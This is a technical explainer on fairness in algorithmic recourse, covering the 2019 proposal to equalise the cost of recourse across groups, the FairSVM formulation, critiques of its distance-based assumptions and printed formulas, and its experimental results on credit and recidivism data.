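# Equalising the cost of recourse across groups in algorithmic decisions

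## Recourse and why its cost can differ between groups

Algorithmic recourse is the ability of a person rejected by a computer model to obtain a favourable decision by changing the facts about themselves that the model uses. These models are classifiers, programs fitted to records of past cases that sort applicants for a loan, a job, a flat or a public service into accepted and rejected. A person's cost of recourse is the least effort, under some stated measure, that would turn their rejection into an acceptance. That effort may be small or very large, and sometimes no effort is enough. Gupta, Nokhiz and colleagues (2019), in *Equalizing Recourse Across Groups*, proposed training classifiers so that the rejected members of different groups, such as women and men, face the same cost on average. The proposal connected research on what rejected people can do about a decision with research on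 discrimination by algorithms, which had mostly treated people's features as fixed.

### From application to recourse

Suppose a loan applicant has five credit cards, $3,250 of debt, no savings account and no retirement account. These facts make up her feature profile, the only information the lender's classifier uses. A linear classifier gives each feature a weight, adds up the weighted features and compares the total with a threshold. Suppose the total starts at 5.8, falls by 1 for each credit card and 0.8 for each $1,000 of debt, and rises by 1 for each of the two accounts, and the lender approves anyone whose total is zero or higher. Her total is 5.8 − 5 − 2.6 = −1.8, so the lender rejects her.

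The decision boundary is the surface in feature space that separates the people a classifier accepts from those it rejects. Here it consists of the profiles whose total is exactly zero, and she has to reach or cross it to get the loan. She could give up two credit cards or open both accounts, either of which would bring her total to 0.2, or she could pay her debt down to $1,000, which would bring it to exactly zero. Giving up only one card would leave her at −0.8 and still without a loan.

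Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, open with this profile and these three remedies (the weights above are only one set that would produce them). Their paper, which they presented at a conference on fairness and accountability in January 2019, gave recourse a formal definition in machine learning. Write $x$ for a person's profile and $a$ for an action, meaning a list of changes to the features. For a classifier $f$ that outputs +1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection, the problem is

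$$\min_{a \in A(x)} \ \mathrm{cost}(a; x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x + a) = +1.$$

The set $A(x)$ holds the actions open to that person. Ustun and colleagues exclude changes to immutable features such as age, changes in an impossible direction (people can gain a doctorate but not lose one), and changes that give a fractional value to a feature counted in whole units, such as going from five credit cards to half a card. The cost function assigns a number to each remaining action, with zero for doing nothing and higher numbers for larger changes. If the problem has a solution, it is the lowest-cost action that reverses the decision. If it has none, the person has no recourse under that model.

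Dollars, months and credit cards share no common unit, so Ustun and colleagues measure a change by how many percentiles it moves a person within the population. To audit a whole model, they use the largest percentile shift among the changed features. A minimum cost of 0.25 then means that every successful action moves at least one feature by 25 percentiles or more. To advise individuals, they add up the shifts across features, counting those near the top of the scale more heavily. Raising an income from the 90th to the 95th percentile, for example, costs more than six times as much as raising it from the 50th to the 55th. Under both measures, a given percentile shift counts as equally hard for every feature unless an expert supplies other rates.

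To find the lowest-cost action, they restrict each feature to a grid of possible values and use an integer-programming solver, which is software for optimising over discrete choices. The solver took less than a tenth of a second per person in their experiments. The procedure then excludes the combination of features it has just used and solves again, until it has enough alternatives or none are left. The result is a flipset, a list of actions that would each reverse the decision if carried out in full. The applicant's flipset has three items, and the third requires her to make two changes together.

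A flipset differs from a counterfactual explanation, which shows a rejected person a nearby feature profile that the model would accept. *On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (von Kügelgen, Karimi and colleagues, 2020) restates the usual definition, in which this is the closest profile on the other side of the decision boundary, with no condition on how the person would reach it. For the applicant above, with debt counted in thousands of dollars and distance measured in a straight line, the closest profile has about 4.5 credit cards, $2,850 of debt and half of each account, which she cannot achieve. If a model used age, the closest profile might well be that of a younger or older person. Ustun and colleagues add that a search limited to changes seen in the training data can overlook a workable action, so an empty result does not prove that someone lacks recourse.

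### Fair decisions with unequal recourse

Anti-discrimination law restricts decisions based on attributes such as sex, race or age, and people who share one of these attributes form a protected group. Most work on fairness in machine learning compares a classifier's decisions across these groups. Demographic parity requires the acceptance rate, the share of a group that the classifier accepts, to be equal across groups. If 200 women and 100 men apply for a loan and the lender approves 80 of the women, it must approve 40 of the men to satisfy demographic parity.

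Demographic parity takes no account of who would repay. Equal opportunity, which Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed in 2016, requires the classifier to accept the same share of qualified members in each group. This share is called the true positive rate. If 100 women and 40 men would repay, and the lender approves 70 of those women, it must approve 28 of those men. Lenders can check both criteria using only their decisions and a record of who was qualified.

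Demographic parity and equal opportunity don't measure what happens to people after a rejection. Von Kügelgen and colleagues illustrate this with two groups whose incomes follow bell curves with the same average but standard deviations of 1 and 2. The lender approves everyone whose income is above that average, and by assumption these are exactly the people who deserve approval. Half of each group gets a credit card and no qualified person is rejected, so both criteria are met. But the average rejected person falls short of the cut-off by about 0.8 in the first group and about 1.6 in the second, so rejected members of the second group must raise their incomes twice as much, on average, to get the same card. Conversely, a classifier can reject very different shares of two groups even when their average cost of recourse is the same.

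### How gaps arise in real data

The bell curves are invented, but Ustun and colleagues also found differences in credit data. In one case, they trained a logistic regression, a standard linear model that outputs a probability, on records of 1,000 German borrowers, leaving out sex. The spread of recourse costs still differed between women and men with the same true outcome and similar predicted risk.

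In one matched pair, for example, the data recorded both people as good customers, but the model gave them similar, low odds of being so. Each had a flipset item that involved the size of the loan, its length and having a telephone. Under these items, the woman had to cut her request from $7,432 to $912, about an eighth of what she wanted, and from 36 months to 7. The man had to cut his from $15,857 to $3,684, a little under a quarter, and from 36 months to 21. The other items in the two flipsets change different features and are harder to compare. Ustun and colleagues offer the whole experiment as an illustration of what an audit can find, so it is weak evidence about how large such gaps usually are.

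Ustun and colleagues found a much larger gap by age in their second data set, and its cause is clearer because they created it. Many young adults in the United States lack the credit history needed to appear in the data lenders use to build scores. To imitate this, Ustun and colleagues trained one model on 112,500 people and another on the same people minus the 14,380 who were under 35. They set the thresholds so that each model approved 10% of applicants. The median cost of recourse for young adults was 0.14 under the first model and 0.66 under the second. Half of them would therefore have had to move some feature by 66 percentiles or more under the second model. The two models differed less for other ages. Because the approval rate, the permitted actions and the cost function were the same for both models, the missing young people account for the difference.

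Ordinary modelling choices can also raise the cost of recourse. Using data on 30,000 credit card customers, Ustun and colleagues varied a penalty that leads a model to use fewer features. Test error hardly changed, but the median cost of recourse rose from 0.20 to 0.39, and at high penalties some people had no recourse at all. They traced this to a feature recording whether a customer had *ever* defaulted, which nobody can undo, and suggested replacing it with one for recent default. They did not split these results by group. Still, where an unchangeable feature like this is more common in one group than another, a developer's choice between two equally accurate models also affects how hard it will be for that group to recover from a rejection.

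### What the law requires

No rule in American credit law or in the main European laws on automated decisions requires recourse to cost the same across groups. In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them, according to *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)* (2026), a guide from the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). The reasons must match factors the lender actually scored, but under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* a notice may read "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short, and it need not state what change would suffice. The bureau's rules also contained an "effects test", under which a neutral practice could count as discrimination because of its results. The bureau removed the test in April 2026, and two organisations sued over the change that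 October, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of solely automated decisions that significantly affect them. The AI Act adds a right to an explanation of decisions based on high-risk systems, which include credit scoring, but the main compliance date for those systems is now 2 December 2027, according to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026).

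### The 2019 proposal

Ustun and colleagues built tools to measure recourse in models that had already been trained. In a preprint posted to arXiv on 10 September 2019, Vivek Gupta, Pegah Nokhiz, Chitradeep Dutta Roy and Suresh Venkatasubramanian asked how to train an accurate classifier whose rejections do not burden some groups more than others.

Gupta and colleagues give the example of a lender who rejects someone's application for a small business loan because of a low credit score and advises them to double their net worth. That advice is already unreasonable, and it is worse if applicants from another demographic group are told that an inexpensive course on money management would be enough. Gupta and colleagues argue that a system could in this way offer one group token recourse while covertly discriminating against it, and they base the case for equal recourse on people's agency over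 decisions that affect them. They measure the cost of recourse as a person's distance from the decision boundary, and they try to bring the average distances of each group's rejected members close together.

They offer two ways of training such a classifier. For support vector machines, which place the boundary so as to leave a wide margin between the two classes, they add the gap between the groups' average distances to the quantity that training minimises. They retrain in rounds because each new boundary changes who is rejected. For black-box models, where no formula for the distance is available, they use a simple local approximation of the model to estimate each person's distance. They then retrain with less weight on the rejected people farthest from acceptance, which should draw the boundary towards those people.

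## The 2019 measure of equal recourse and what it assumes

Both training methods have the same target, which Gupta and colleagues define as a limit on the difference between the two groups' average recourse costs. Each average is taken over all the rejected people in the group.

### The definitions

Write $h$ for the classifier, with outputs $+1$ and $-1$ as before, and $d(x, x')$ for a distance between two feature profiles, which stands for the effort of moving from $x$ to $x'$. A rejected person with profile $x$ has the cost

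$$r(x) = \min_{x' :\, h(x') = 1} d(x, x'),$$

the distance to the nearest profile that the classifier accepts. Gupta and colleagues call this number the person's "recourse". The name is confusing, because someone with a large "recourse" in this sense is far from acceptance, and "cost of recourse" describes it better.

For a linear classifier with weights $w$ and intercept $b$, the straight-line distance to the boundary is $|w^\top x + b| / \lVert w \rVert$, the absolute value of the person's total divided by the length of the weight vector. The loan applicant with five credit cards had a total of −1.8, and the weights had absolute values of 1, 0.8, 1 and 1. The length of the weight vector is $\sqrt{1 + 0.64 + 1 + 1} \approx 1.91$, so the cost of recourse is about 0.94.

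Gupta and colleagues then split the people in the data into two groups, $G_1$ and $G_{-1}$. Let $G_j^-$ be the members of group $j$ whom the classifier rejects, and $r(G_j^-)$ the average of their costs. Problem 1 of the paper is to find the classifier that solves

$$\min_h \ \sum_i \ell(h(x_i), y_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \left| r(G_1^-) - r(G_{-1}^-) \right| \le \epsilon.$$

Here $y_i$ is the recorded outcome for person $i$, $\ell$ is a penalty for predicting it wrongly, and $\epsilon$ is a tolerance the developer picks. The quantity between the bars is the recourse gap.

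The constraint limits the difference between the two groups' average distances but not the averages themselves. With a tolerance of 0.1, a classifier satisfies the constraint if both groups have an average distance of 5, but violates it if the averages are 1 and 1.5. Because the constraint uses the absolute difference, a gap in favour of a historically disadvantaged group violates it just as a gap against that group does. Some later researchers preferred a one-sided measure. *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?* (2026) sets the disparity to zero whenever the unprivileged group has the easier path.

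The boundary also determines whose costs enter the averages, so the gap can change erratically as the boundary moves. Suppose three rejected women fall short of a cut-off score by 0.6, 1.0 and 1.4, and two rejected men by 0.4 and 0.8. The averages are 1.0 and 0.6, a gap of 0.4. If the lender lowers the cut-off by 0.5, the nearer man is accepted and the gap falls to 0.2. If the lender lowers it by 0.7 instead, the nearest woman is accepted too, and the gap returns to 0.4.

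### Leaving out the permitted actions

Ustun and colleagues search for the minimum only among the actions open to the person. Gupta and colleagues search among all accepted profiles, so $x'$ can even be the profile of a younger person. They say they want to optimise recourse across groups, whereas a set of permitted actions is for producing a flipset for a specific individual. They add that a developer who needs flipsets can still run the integer-programming method on the finished classifier, with the immutable features locked. Dropping the restriction also simplifies the arithmetic, because the distance for a linear classifier then has a one-line formula and every rejected person has a finite cost to average.

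The 2019 measure assumes that every feature can be changed. How much this distorts the comparison between groups depends on the model. If a linear classifier has a weight of 3 on age and 4 on income, a person with a score of −10 is 10/5 = 2 from the decision boundary when both features can change, and 10/4 = 2.5 when only income can. The distance grows by the same factor of 1.25 for every rejected person, so two groups with equal average distances still have equal averages when age is fixed, and any gap between groups is 25% wider than the measure shows.

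That reassurance disappears when features have limits. Ustun and colleagues describe a classifier that, in effect, accepts only people who have every item on a list of yes-or-no features. If one item is immutable, anyone without it has no recourse. In *Prediction without Preclusion*, Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues (2023) call such a prediction fixed and give a procedure for finding the people who receive one. Under the 2019 measure, these people would have an ordinary finite cost, so a group with many of them could look no worse off than any other.

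This is in tension with the 2019 paper's own argument that a decision based on factors people can't realistically change, such as gender or race, takes away their agency and is unjust. The problem also seems to affect the paper's experiments. One of the four data sets has ten features covering people's finances, age and dependents. Ustun and colleagues treat age and number of dependents as unchangeable in the same data. Gupta and colleagues use it to compare people under 35 with everyone else. If they measured distance along all ten features, part of the computed cost for a rejected 28-year-old may come from having to grow older.

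### The credit-card example

The two-group credit-card example of von Kügelgen and colleagues is simple enough to work through exactly. With incomes measured from the average that the groups share, the cut-off is at zero and the standard deviations are 1 and 2. For a group with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average shortfall of the rejected is

$$\int_0^\infty s \cdot \frac{2}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\, e^{-s^2/(2\sigma^2)}\, ds \;=\; \sigma\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}} \;\approx\; 0.80\,\sigma,$$

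where the factor 2 is there because the rejected make up half of the group. The averages are therefore about 0.80 and 1.60, and the recourse gap is 0.80. Although this classifier makes no mistakes, it solves Problem 1 only if the developer sets the tolerance at 0.80 or above.

Moving the cut-off barely narrows the gap in average shortfall. At −1, the average shortfalls are about 0.53 and 1.28, a gap of 0.76. The lender accepts 84% of the first group and 69% of the second, and if the groups are the same size, about 27% of all applicants get a card they should not have. At +1, the shortfalls are 1.29 and 2.02, a gap of 0.73, and the lender wrongly rejects 27% of applicants. The gap approaches zero only as the lender accepts nearly everyone or nearly no one. Von Kügelgen and colleagues note that perfectly fair recourse in this case would require a constant classifier, one that approves every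 card or none, and they look at subsidies for the second group instead.

In this example, income is a single feature measured in a single unit, and it doesn't depend on any other feature in the model. Most of the measure's difficulties arise when these conditions don't hold.

### Distance as a stand-in for effort

*Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) identifies two assumptions that allow the distance between profiles to serve as the cost of an action. The first is that a person who makes the listed changes will reach the target profile. The second is that a larger distance always means a higher cost.

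Any distance over several features needs an exchange rate between them, usually set from the spread of the training data. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, point out that a year on the job might be equated with $5,000 of annual income in one lender's data and $10,000 in a competitor's. Neither rate is based on how hard it is for the applicant to gain a year on the job or a raise. The choice of rate can change which group looks worse off. Suppose that the shortest route to acceptance is $10,000 more income for rejected women and 18 more months in a job for rejected men. At the first lender's rate, the women's distance is equivalent to 2 years in a job and the men's to 1.5, so the women look worse off. At the second lender's rate, the women's distance is equivalent to only 1 year, so the men look worse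 off.

Gupta and colleagues allow for some features being harder to change than others by including a factor $c_j$ that scales each feature $j$. But they set every factor to 1 in their experiments and offer no method for choosing other values. Distance can also fail to measure effort at all. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020) gives the example of someone who takes more than the recommended dose of a headache medicine and still has the headache. This person has made more effort than someone who took the correct dose and recovered, yet has moved less far.

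The measure also assumes that people can change one feature without affecting the others, which von Kügelgen and colleagues call the assumption of independently manipulable features. Karimi and colleagues describe a lender that adds an applicant's salary to five times their bank balance and requires a total of $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 is $25,000 short, and appears to need a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But if such applicants save 30% of their salary, a raise of only $10,000 also adds $3,000 to the balance, and together these close the shortfall. If members of another group with the same profile could save only 10% of a raise, they would need a raise of about $16,700, even though the measured distance is the same for both groups.

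Linked features can also make the true cost higher than the distance. In an example from Barocas and colleagues, an applicant takes a better-paid job to raise their income, but this resets their length of employment, and the lender rejects them again. Von Kügelgen and colleagues worked out a causal fix for group comparisons, which computes costs from a model of how features affect one another.

Even with the right links between features, the same change may be easy for one person and hard for another. Barrainkua, De Toni and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden*, imagine an algorithm that tells every rejected student to retake a standardised test. Students whose families can pay for tutoring and several attempts lose little, but students without the money or the time may be unable to follow the advice. Yetukuri, Hardy and colleagues,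 in *Providing Fair Recourse over Plausible Groups*, object to a universal cost function for the same reason, because where access to education differs by race, applicants of different races are not equally able to act on advice to gain a qualification.

This assumption matters more than the others for a criterion about groups, because an error that differs by group directly distorts the measured gap between them. An error that is the same for everyone, such as a poor choice of units when the rejected members of both groups lack the same things, tends to inflate or shrink both averages together. A classifier could therefore satisfy Problem 1 exactly and still require far more of one group, and an auditor who had only the distances could not tell.

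### Averages, groups and time

The remaining assumptions concern how the costs are combined and how long they stay valid.

An average describes a group well only if its members are fairly alike. In *Fairness Aware Counterfactuals for Subgroups*, Kavouras, Giannopoulos and colleagues (2023) give an example in which four of a group's five members can reach acceptance at a cost of 2 or less, but the fifth, with a cost of 6, makes the group look worse off than the other. Gupta and colleagues anticipated part of this objection by suggesting, as future work, equalising the whole distributions of cost and not only the means, for instance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. This would be a stricter requirement, since two groups can have the same mean cost even if one consists of people at a middling distance from acceptance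 and the other of people who are either very near or very far.

The measure averages the cost of recourse over only the rejected members of each group, so it does not account for the share of the group that the classifier rejects. Barrainkua and colleagues observe that a group with 100 rejected members and a group with 1,000 can have the same average cost, although recourse burdens ten times as many people in the second group.

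Problem 1 also assumes that there are two groups and that the developer knows which one each person in the training data belongs to. In one of their credit data sets, Gupta and colleagues put married people in one group and everybody else in the other. Dividing people by a single attribute can hide a gap that appears when two attributes are combined. Suppose the average cost is 1 for older women and younger men, and 3 for younger women and older men, with equal numbers in all four categories. Women and men then both average 2, as do older and younger people, even though the average cost is three times as high in two of the categories as in the other two.

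Gupta and colleagues also suggest extending the measure to several groups and attributes in future work. The definition extends easily to more groups. Von Kügelgen and colleagues restate it for any number of them by taking the largest gap between any two. The need for group labels is harder to remove, and Barrainkua and colleagues think developers rarely have the sensitive attributes of everyone in the training data.

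Finally, the measure defines cost as the distance to the current decision boundary, which may move while people act. Barocas and colleagues note that lenders routinely retrain credit models, in some cases because borrowers have changed their behaviour in response to earlier explanations. An applicant who spends six months building up savings may come back to a different cut-off. Even if the model stays the same, a reapplicant who has followed the advice can lose out to a new candidate with a higher score when places are limited, as in the setting of *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (2025). *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) shows that recommendations can become invalid when the population follows a trend over time, even if the method that produced them was designed to be robust. Two groups at equal distances from the boundary face unequal risks that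 the advice will stop working if one group needs longer to follow it.

### Equal recourse and fair prediction

Gupta and colleagues describe recourse as "orthogonal" to the usual notions of fair classification. They argue that those notions apply at the moment of decision, while recourse concerns what a person can do afterwards, so it makes sense to ask about recourse even when a classifier is unfair in other respects. They also say that equalising recourse changes distances to the boundary without necessarily changing the decisions.

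The credit-card example supports the separation as a matter of logic. Von Kügelgen and colleagues also use it to show that even counterfactual fairness, a much stricter standard for predictions, does not guarantee equal recourse. A classifier is counterfactually fair if each person would have received the same decision had they belonged to the other group. In the example, we can think of each person as having an underlying value $u$, which produces an income of $u$ in the first group and $2u$ in the second. Doubling a number never changes its sign, so switching someone's group never changes the lender's decision, but it doubles or halves the shortfall of everyone who is rejected.

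The claim about decisions is weaker, because a boundary can tilt without changing anyone's outcome only if it moves only through a region of feature space with no people in it. Some data sets have such a region between the accepted and the rejected. Where applicants lie close to the boundary on both sides, as in the credit-card example, any shift that alters the distances also accepts or rejects somebody new, which changes acceptance and error rates. Gupta and colleagues left the interaction between fair classification and recourse for further study.

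## Adding the recourse constraint to a support vector machine

Gupta and colleagues considered closing the recourse gap without changing the classifier, by choosing flipsets that give both groups equal costs. They rejected the idea because some people would receive advice with a higher cost than necessary and could still take a lower-cost route across the same boundary, so the boundary itself has to move. They start with the support vector machine, where a person's distance from the boundary has an exact formula. Later papers call the result FairSVM.

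### The support vector machine

A linear support vector machine gives each person a score $w^\top x + b$ and accepts those who score above zero. Many boundaries may separate the good cases from the bad ones about equally well, and training picks the one with the widest empty band, or margin, around it. By convention, the score is +1 and −1 at the edges of the band. The band is then $2/\lVert w \rVert$ wide, so a shorter weight vector gives a wider margin.

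Real data overlap, so training lets people fall inside the band or on the wrong side of the boundary, at a price. Write $y_i$ for the recorded outcome, +1 or −1, and $\xi_i$ for person $i$'s slack, the amount by which their score misses the correct edge of the band. The ordinary machine solves

$$\min_{w,b,\xi}\ \tfrac{1}{2} w^\top w + \nu \sum_i \xi_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i(w^\top x_i + b) \ge 1 - \xi_i,\ \ \xi_i \ge 0,$$

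where $\nu$ is the price of a unit of slack.

The shortest path from a person to the boundary runs at a right angle to it, which is the direction of $w$. Moving from $x$ to $x + t w$ changes the score by $t\lVert w \rVert^2$, so the score reaches zero at $t = -(w^\top x + b)/\lVert w \rVert^2$. The length of that move gives the distance formula used earlier:

$$|t|\,\lVert w \rVert = \frac{|w^\top x + b|}{\lVert w \rVert}.$$

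For the loan applicant with a total of −1.8, $t$ is about 0.49, and changing each feature by 0.49 times its weight gives the unattainable closest profile described earlier.

### A price on the recourse gap

Let $u$ be the average cost of recourse in group $G_1$ minus the average in group $G_{-1}$, counting rejected people only. Gupta and colleagues add a bound $\mathcal{E}$ on this difference to the ordinary problem and charge for it:

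$$\min_{w,b,\mathcal{E},\xi}\ \tfrac{1}{2} w^\top w + \lambda\,\mathcal{E} + \nu \sum_i \xi_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad -\mathcal{E} \le u \le \mathcal{E}$$

together with the same slack constraints as before. Problem 1 had a fixed tolerance that the developer picked. Here training chooses the bound itself and pays $\lambda$ for each unit of it, so it always sets $\mathcal{E} = |u|$ and the extra term amounts to a penalty of $\lambda |u|$. With $\lambda = 0$ the problem is the ordinary machine again. A developer who wants the gap below some figure has to try several values of $\lambda$ and look at what each one produces.

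The distance formula has $\lVert w \rVert$ in the denominator, which would break the problem's simple quadratic form. Gupta and colleagues therefore multiply the distances by $\lVert w \rVert$, leaving only the scores, and justify this as measuring the gap in units of the margin. But halving both $w$ and $b$ halves $u$ while leaving the boundary and every real distance unchanged. Training can therefore reduce the penalty by widening the margin, without bringing anybody closer to acceptance. Widening the margin also puts more people inside the band and raises their slack, but a smaller $u$ is still not in itself evidence that the real gap is smaller.

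### The pseudo recourse point

Solvers usually handle a support vector machine in its dual form, which has one unknown number $\gamma_i$ for each training example and builds the weights as a combination of the examples, $w = \sum_i \gamma_i y_i x_i$. The bound on the gap has two sides, $u \le \mathcal{E}$ and $u \ge -\mathcal{E}$, and each side adds a non-negative multiplier, $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$. Setting the derivative with respect to $\mathcal{E}$ to zero forces $\rho_1 + \rho_2 = \lambda$. Only the difference $\gamma_{n+1} = \rho_2 - \rho_1$ appears in the weights, and it lies between $-\lambda$ and $\lambda$:

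$$w = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \gamma_i y_i x_i + \gamma_{n+1}\, x_{n+1}, \qquad x_{n+1} = \sum_{j=1}^{n} g(x_j)\, p_j\, C x_j.$$

Here $g(x_j)$ is +1 or −1 according to the person's group, $p_j$ is zero for accepted people and a fixed share for rejected ones, and $C$ is a diagonal matrix of the feature costs $c_j$. Gupta and colleagues call $x_{n+1}$, which does not represent a real person, a pseudo recourse point. If the shares in each group add up to one, it is the average profile of the rejected members of $G_1$ minus that of the rejected members of $G_{-1}$.

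Treating this vector as one more training example with the label +1 gives a standard quadratic programme:

$$\min_{\gamma}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j=1}^{n+1} \gamma_i \gamma_j y_i y_j\, x_i^\top x_j - \sum_{i=1}^{n} \gamma_i$$

$$\text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i=1}^{n} \gamma_i y_i + \gamma_{n+1} y^c = 0, \quad 0 \le \gamma_i \le \nu, \quad -\lambda \le \gamma_{n+1} \le \lambda,$$

where $y^c = \sum_j g(x_j) p_j$. Off-the-shelf software can solve it, in time that grows with roughly the cube of the number of people.

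Scores are linear, so a group's average score is the score of its average profile. When all feature costs are 1 and the shares add up to one, $u$ equals $w^\top x_{n+1}$, the score of the pseudo point without the intercept. It is zero when the boundary is parallel to the line joining the average rejected members of the two groups. In a toy example in the 2019 paper, this happens as $\lambda$ grows and the boundary tilts towards the worse-off group.

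Tilting can require undesirable changes to the classifier. Suppose rejected women score lower than rejected men, on average, on every feature that counts in an applicant's favour. A linear classifier with positive weights on all of those features then cannot make $u$ zero for that set of rejected people. Making $u$ zero would require ignoring useful features, counting one of them against applicants, or using group membership as an input to offset the difference.

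### Why the machine retrains

The pseudo point depends on who is rejected, which depends on the classifier being trained. To avoid this circularity, Gupta and colleagues compute the pseudo point from the previous classifier's rejections. They first train an ordinary support vector machine, with $\lambda = 0$. In each later round, they compute the pseudo point and solve the quadratic programme with the chosen $\lambda$, stopping when two consecutive rounds give the same predictions.

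A solver can complete each round, but the sequence of rounds may never converge, and Gupta and colleagues do not prove that it does. For example, an applicant near the boundary might be so far from her group's average that she pulls the boundary past her. She would then be accepted and no longer count in the next round, so the boundary would move back and she would be rejected again. Gupta and colleagues ran ten rounds in their experiments.

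### Three problems with the printed formulas

**Who is in the denominator.** Problem 1 averages over the rejected members of each group. The formula that goes into training is

$$u = \sum_{i=1}^{n} g(x_i)\, \frac{1 - h^t(x_i)}{2\,|G_{g(x_i)}|}\, (w^\top C x_i + b),$$

where $h^t$ is the previous round's classifier. The factor $(1 - h^t(x_i))/2$ is 1 for rejected people and 0 for the rest, so only rejected people enter the sum. But the denominator is the size of the whole group.

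Suppose there are two groups of 100 people, with 50 rejected in the first and 10 in the second, and the rejected people in both groups are on average 1 away from the boundary. The gap under Problem 1 is 0, but the printed regulariser compares 50/100 with 10/100 and gives a gap of 0.4. If the 10 rejected people in the second group were instead 5 away on average, the gap under Problem 1 would be 4, but the regulariser would compare 0.5 with 0.5 and add no penalty.

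This interpretation is based on the notation, and the program may have done something else. The paper doesn't link to its code, and the indirect evidence is mixed. If the shares $p_j$ were divided by the number rejected, $y^c$ would always be 1 − 1 = 0 and would drop out of the quadratic programme. Gupta and colleagues carry it through the whole derivation as a constant, which fits the whole-group denominator. But Barrainkua and colleagues found that FairSVM balanced the average cost among rejected people but not the cost averaged over the whole group, the opposite of what one would expect if training had penalised the whole-group figure.

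Other researchers have used the whole-group average on purpose. Sharma, Gee and colleagues (2020), in *FaiR-N*, trained neural networks with a penalty on the difference in average distance between groups, counting accepted people as zero. They describe this difference as a softer version of demographic parity, since replacing every rejected person's distance with 1 would give the difference in rejection rates. They also warn that a large penalty weight reduces accuracy by pushing the model to accept everyone, since a group with no rejected members has an average distance of zero. If FairSVM's code follows its printed formula, it could also meet its recourse constraint by accepting everyone.

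**Unequal feature costs.** To let some features be harder to change than others, the 2019 paper replaces $x$ with $Cx$ and gives the distance as $(w^\top C x + b)/\lVert w \rVert$. The least cost comes out differently if one works it through. Changing the features by $\delta$ costs $\lVert C\delta \rVert$, and the change must satisfy $w^\top(x + \delta) + b = 0$. Writing $z = C\delta$ turns the condition into $(C^{-1}w)^\top z = -(w^\top x + b)$, and the shortest $z$ that meets it has length

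$$\frac{|w^\top x + b|}{\lVert C^{-1} w \rVert}.$$

Suppose a lender adds income to savings, both in thousands of dollars a month, and requires a total of 10. An applicant with an income of 6 and savings of 2 is 2 short. If income is twice as hard to change as savings, the correct cost is $2/\sqrt{1.25} \approx 1.79$, and the easiest way to qualify is to raise income by 0.4 and savings by 1.6. The printed formula doubles her income before scoring her and gives $(12 + 2 - 10)/\sqrt{2} \approx 2.83$. The positive sign would put her on the accepted side of the boundary, even though she was rejected.

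The printed formula would be right if the classifier also took the rescaled profile $Cx$ as its input, but the paper's slack constraints and final decision rule both use $x$. This mismatch did not affect the published results, because Gupta and colleagues set every cost to 1 in their experiments.

With the corrected formula, changing the feature costs cannot reverse which group a fixed linear classifier treats worse. For a given classifier, $\lVert C^{-1}w \rVert$ is the same for everybody, so changing the costs multiplies both groups' averages by the same factor. The same holds for other ways of adding up effort. Mangasarian (1997), in *Arbitrary-Norm Separating Plane*, gave a closed formula for projecting a point onto a plane under any norm, meaning any consistent way of measuring length. If the efforts on different features add up, the loan applicant's cost is her shortfall divided by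 the largest weight, or 1.8. If only the largest single change counts, it is the shortfall divided by the sum of the weights' absolute values, or about 0.47. These choices change which classifier training selects, but reversing the group comparison for a fixed classifier requires costs that differ from person to person.

**Distances in the lifted space.** A kernel lets a support vector machine draw curved boundaries. It works as if each profile $x$ were first mapped to a longer list of numbers $\Phi(x)$, such as squares and products of the original features, and the boundary were flat in that larger space. Gupta and colleagues state that they measure distance to this flat boundary. But people change the original features, such as their income and debt, and groups that are equal by distance in one space can be unequal by distance in the other.

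For example, a classifier might have one feature, income in units of $10,000, and a kernel that squares it. It accepts anyone whose squared income is at least 64, which means an income of at least $80,000. Two rejected women both earn $50,000, and two rejected men earn $10,000 and $70,000. The women's shortfalls in the lifted space are 64 − 25 = 39 each, and the men's are 63 and 15, which also average 39. A constraint that equalises average lifted distances is therefore already satisfied, even though the women need $30,000 more on average and the men need $40,000.

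Sharma and colleagues had a similar problem, because they measured distance by the difference between a network's two raw outputs. They checked this by searching for the nearest accepted profile in the actual features. By that measure, the difference in recourse cost between women and men on a data set of American incomes was 0.68 for an ordinary network and 0.06 for theirs. So closing a gap in a model's internal units can also close it in the actual features, at least in that case. Gupta and colleagues report no such check for their kernels.

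A smaller error may affect the reported numbers for curved boundaries. The paper gives the length of the weight vector as $\mu^\top M \mu$, where $\mu$ collects the multipliers and $M$ the products between examples, but this is the squared length. If the code uses this formula, each reported gap is off by a factor of $\lVert w \rVert$. The percentage reductions would also be off, because the weight vector has a different length before and after the penalty is added.

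### The 2019 experiments

Gupta and colleagues tested the method on samples from four public data sets. The largest sample had 5,000 credit card customers with 13 features, split into married people and everyone else. The other three had 1,000 people each: German borrowers split by sex (59 features), borrowers from Kaggle's Give Me Some Credit competition split at age 35 (10 features), and criminal defendants from data published by ProPublica split by sex (402 features). The task in the ProPublica data was to predict whether someone would reoffend within two years.

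They trained on 80% of each sample and tested on the rest. They used ten-fold cross-validation, which rotates the part of the data held back for checking, to choose the $\lambda$ and polynomial kernel degree that gave the smallest recourse gap. They tried seven values of $\lambda$ between 0.2 and 100, and degrees of 2, 3 and 5, and kept the weight on slack at 10 throughout. They then compared the average gap over repeated runs before and after adding the penalty.

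| Data set | Linear, training | Linear, test | Polynomial, training | Polynomial, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 80% | 0% | 91% | 23% |
| Credit card default | 52% | 29% | 51% | 50% |
| ProPublica | 84% | 16% | 99% | 23% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 90% | 9% | 100% | 55% |
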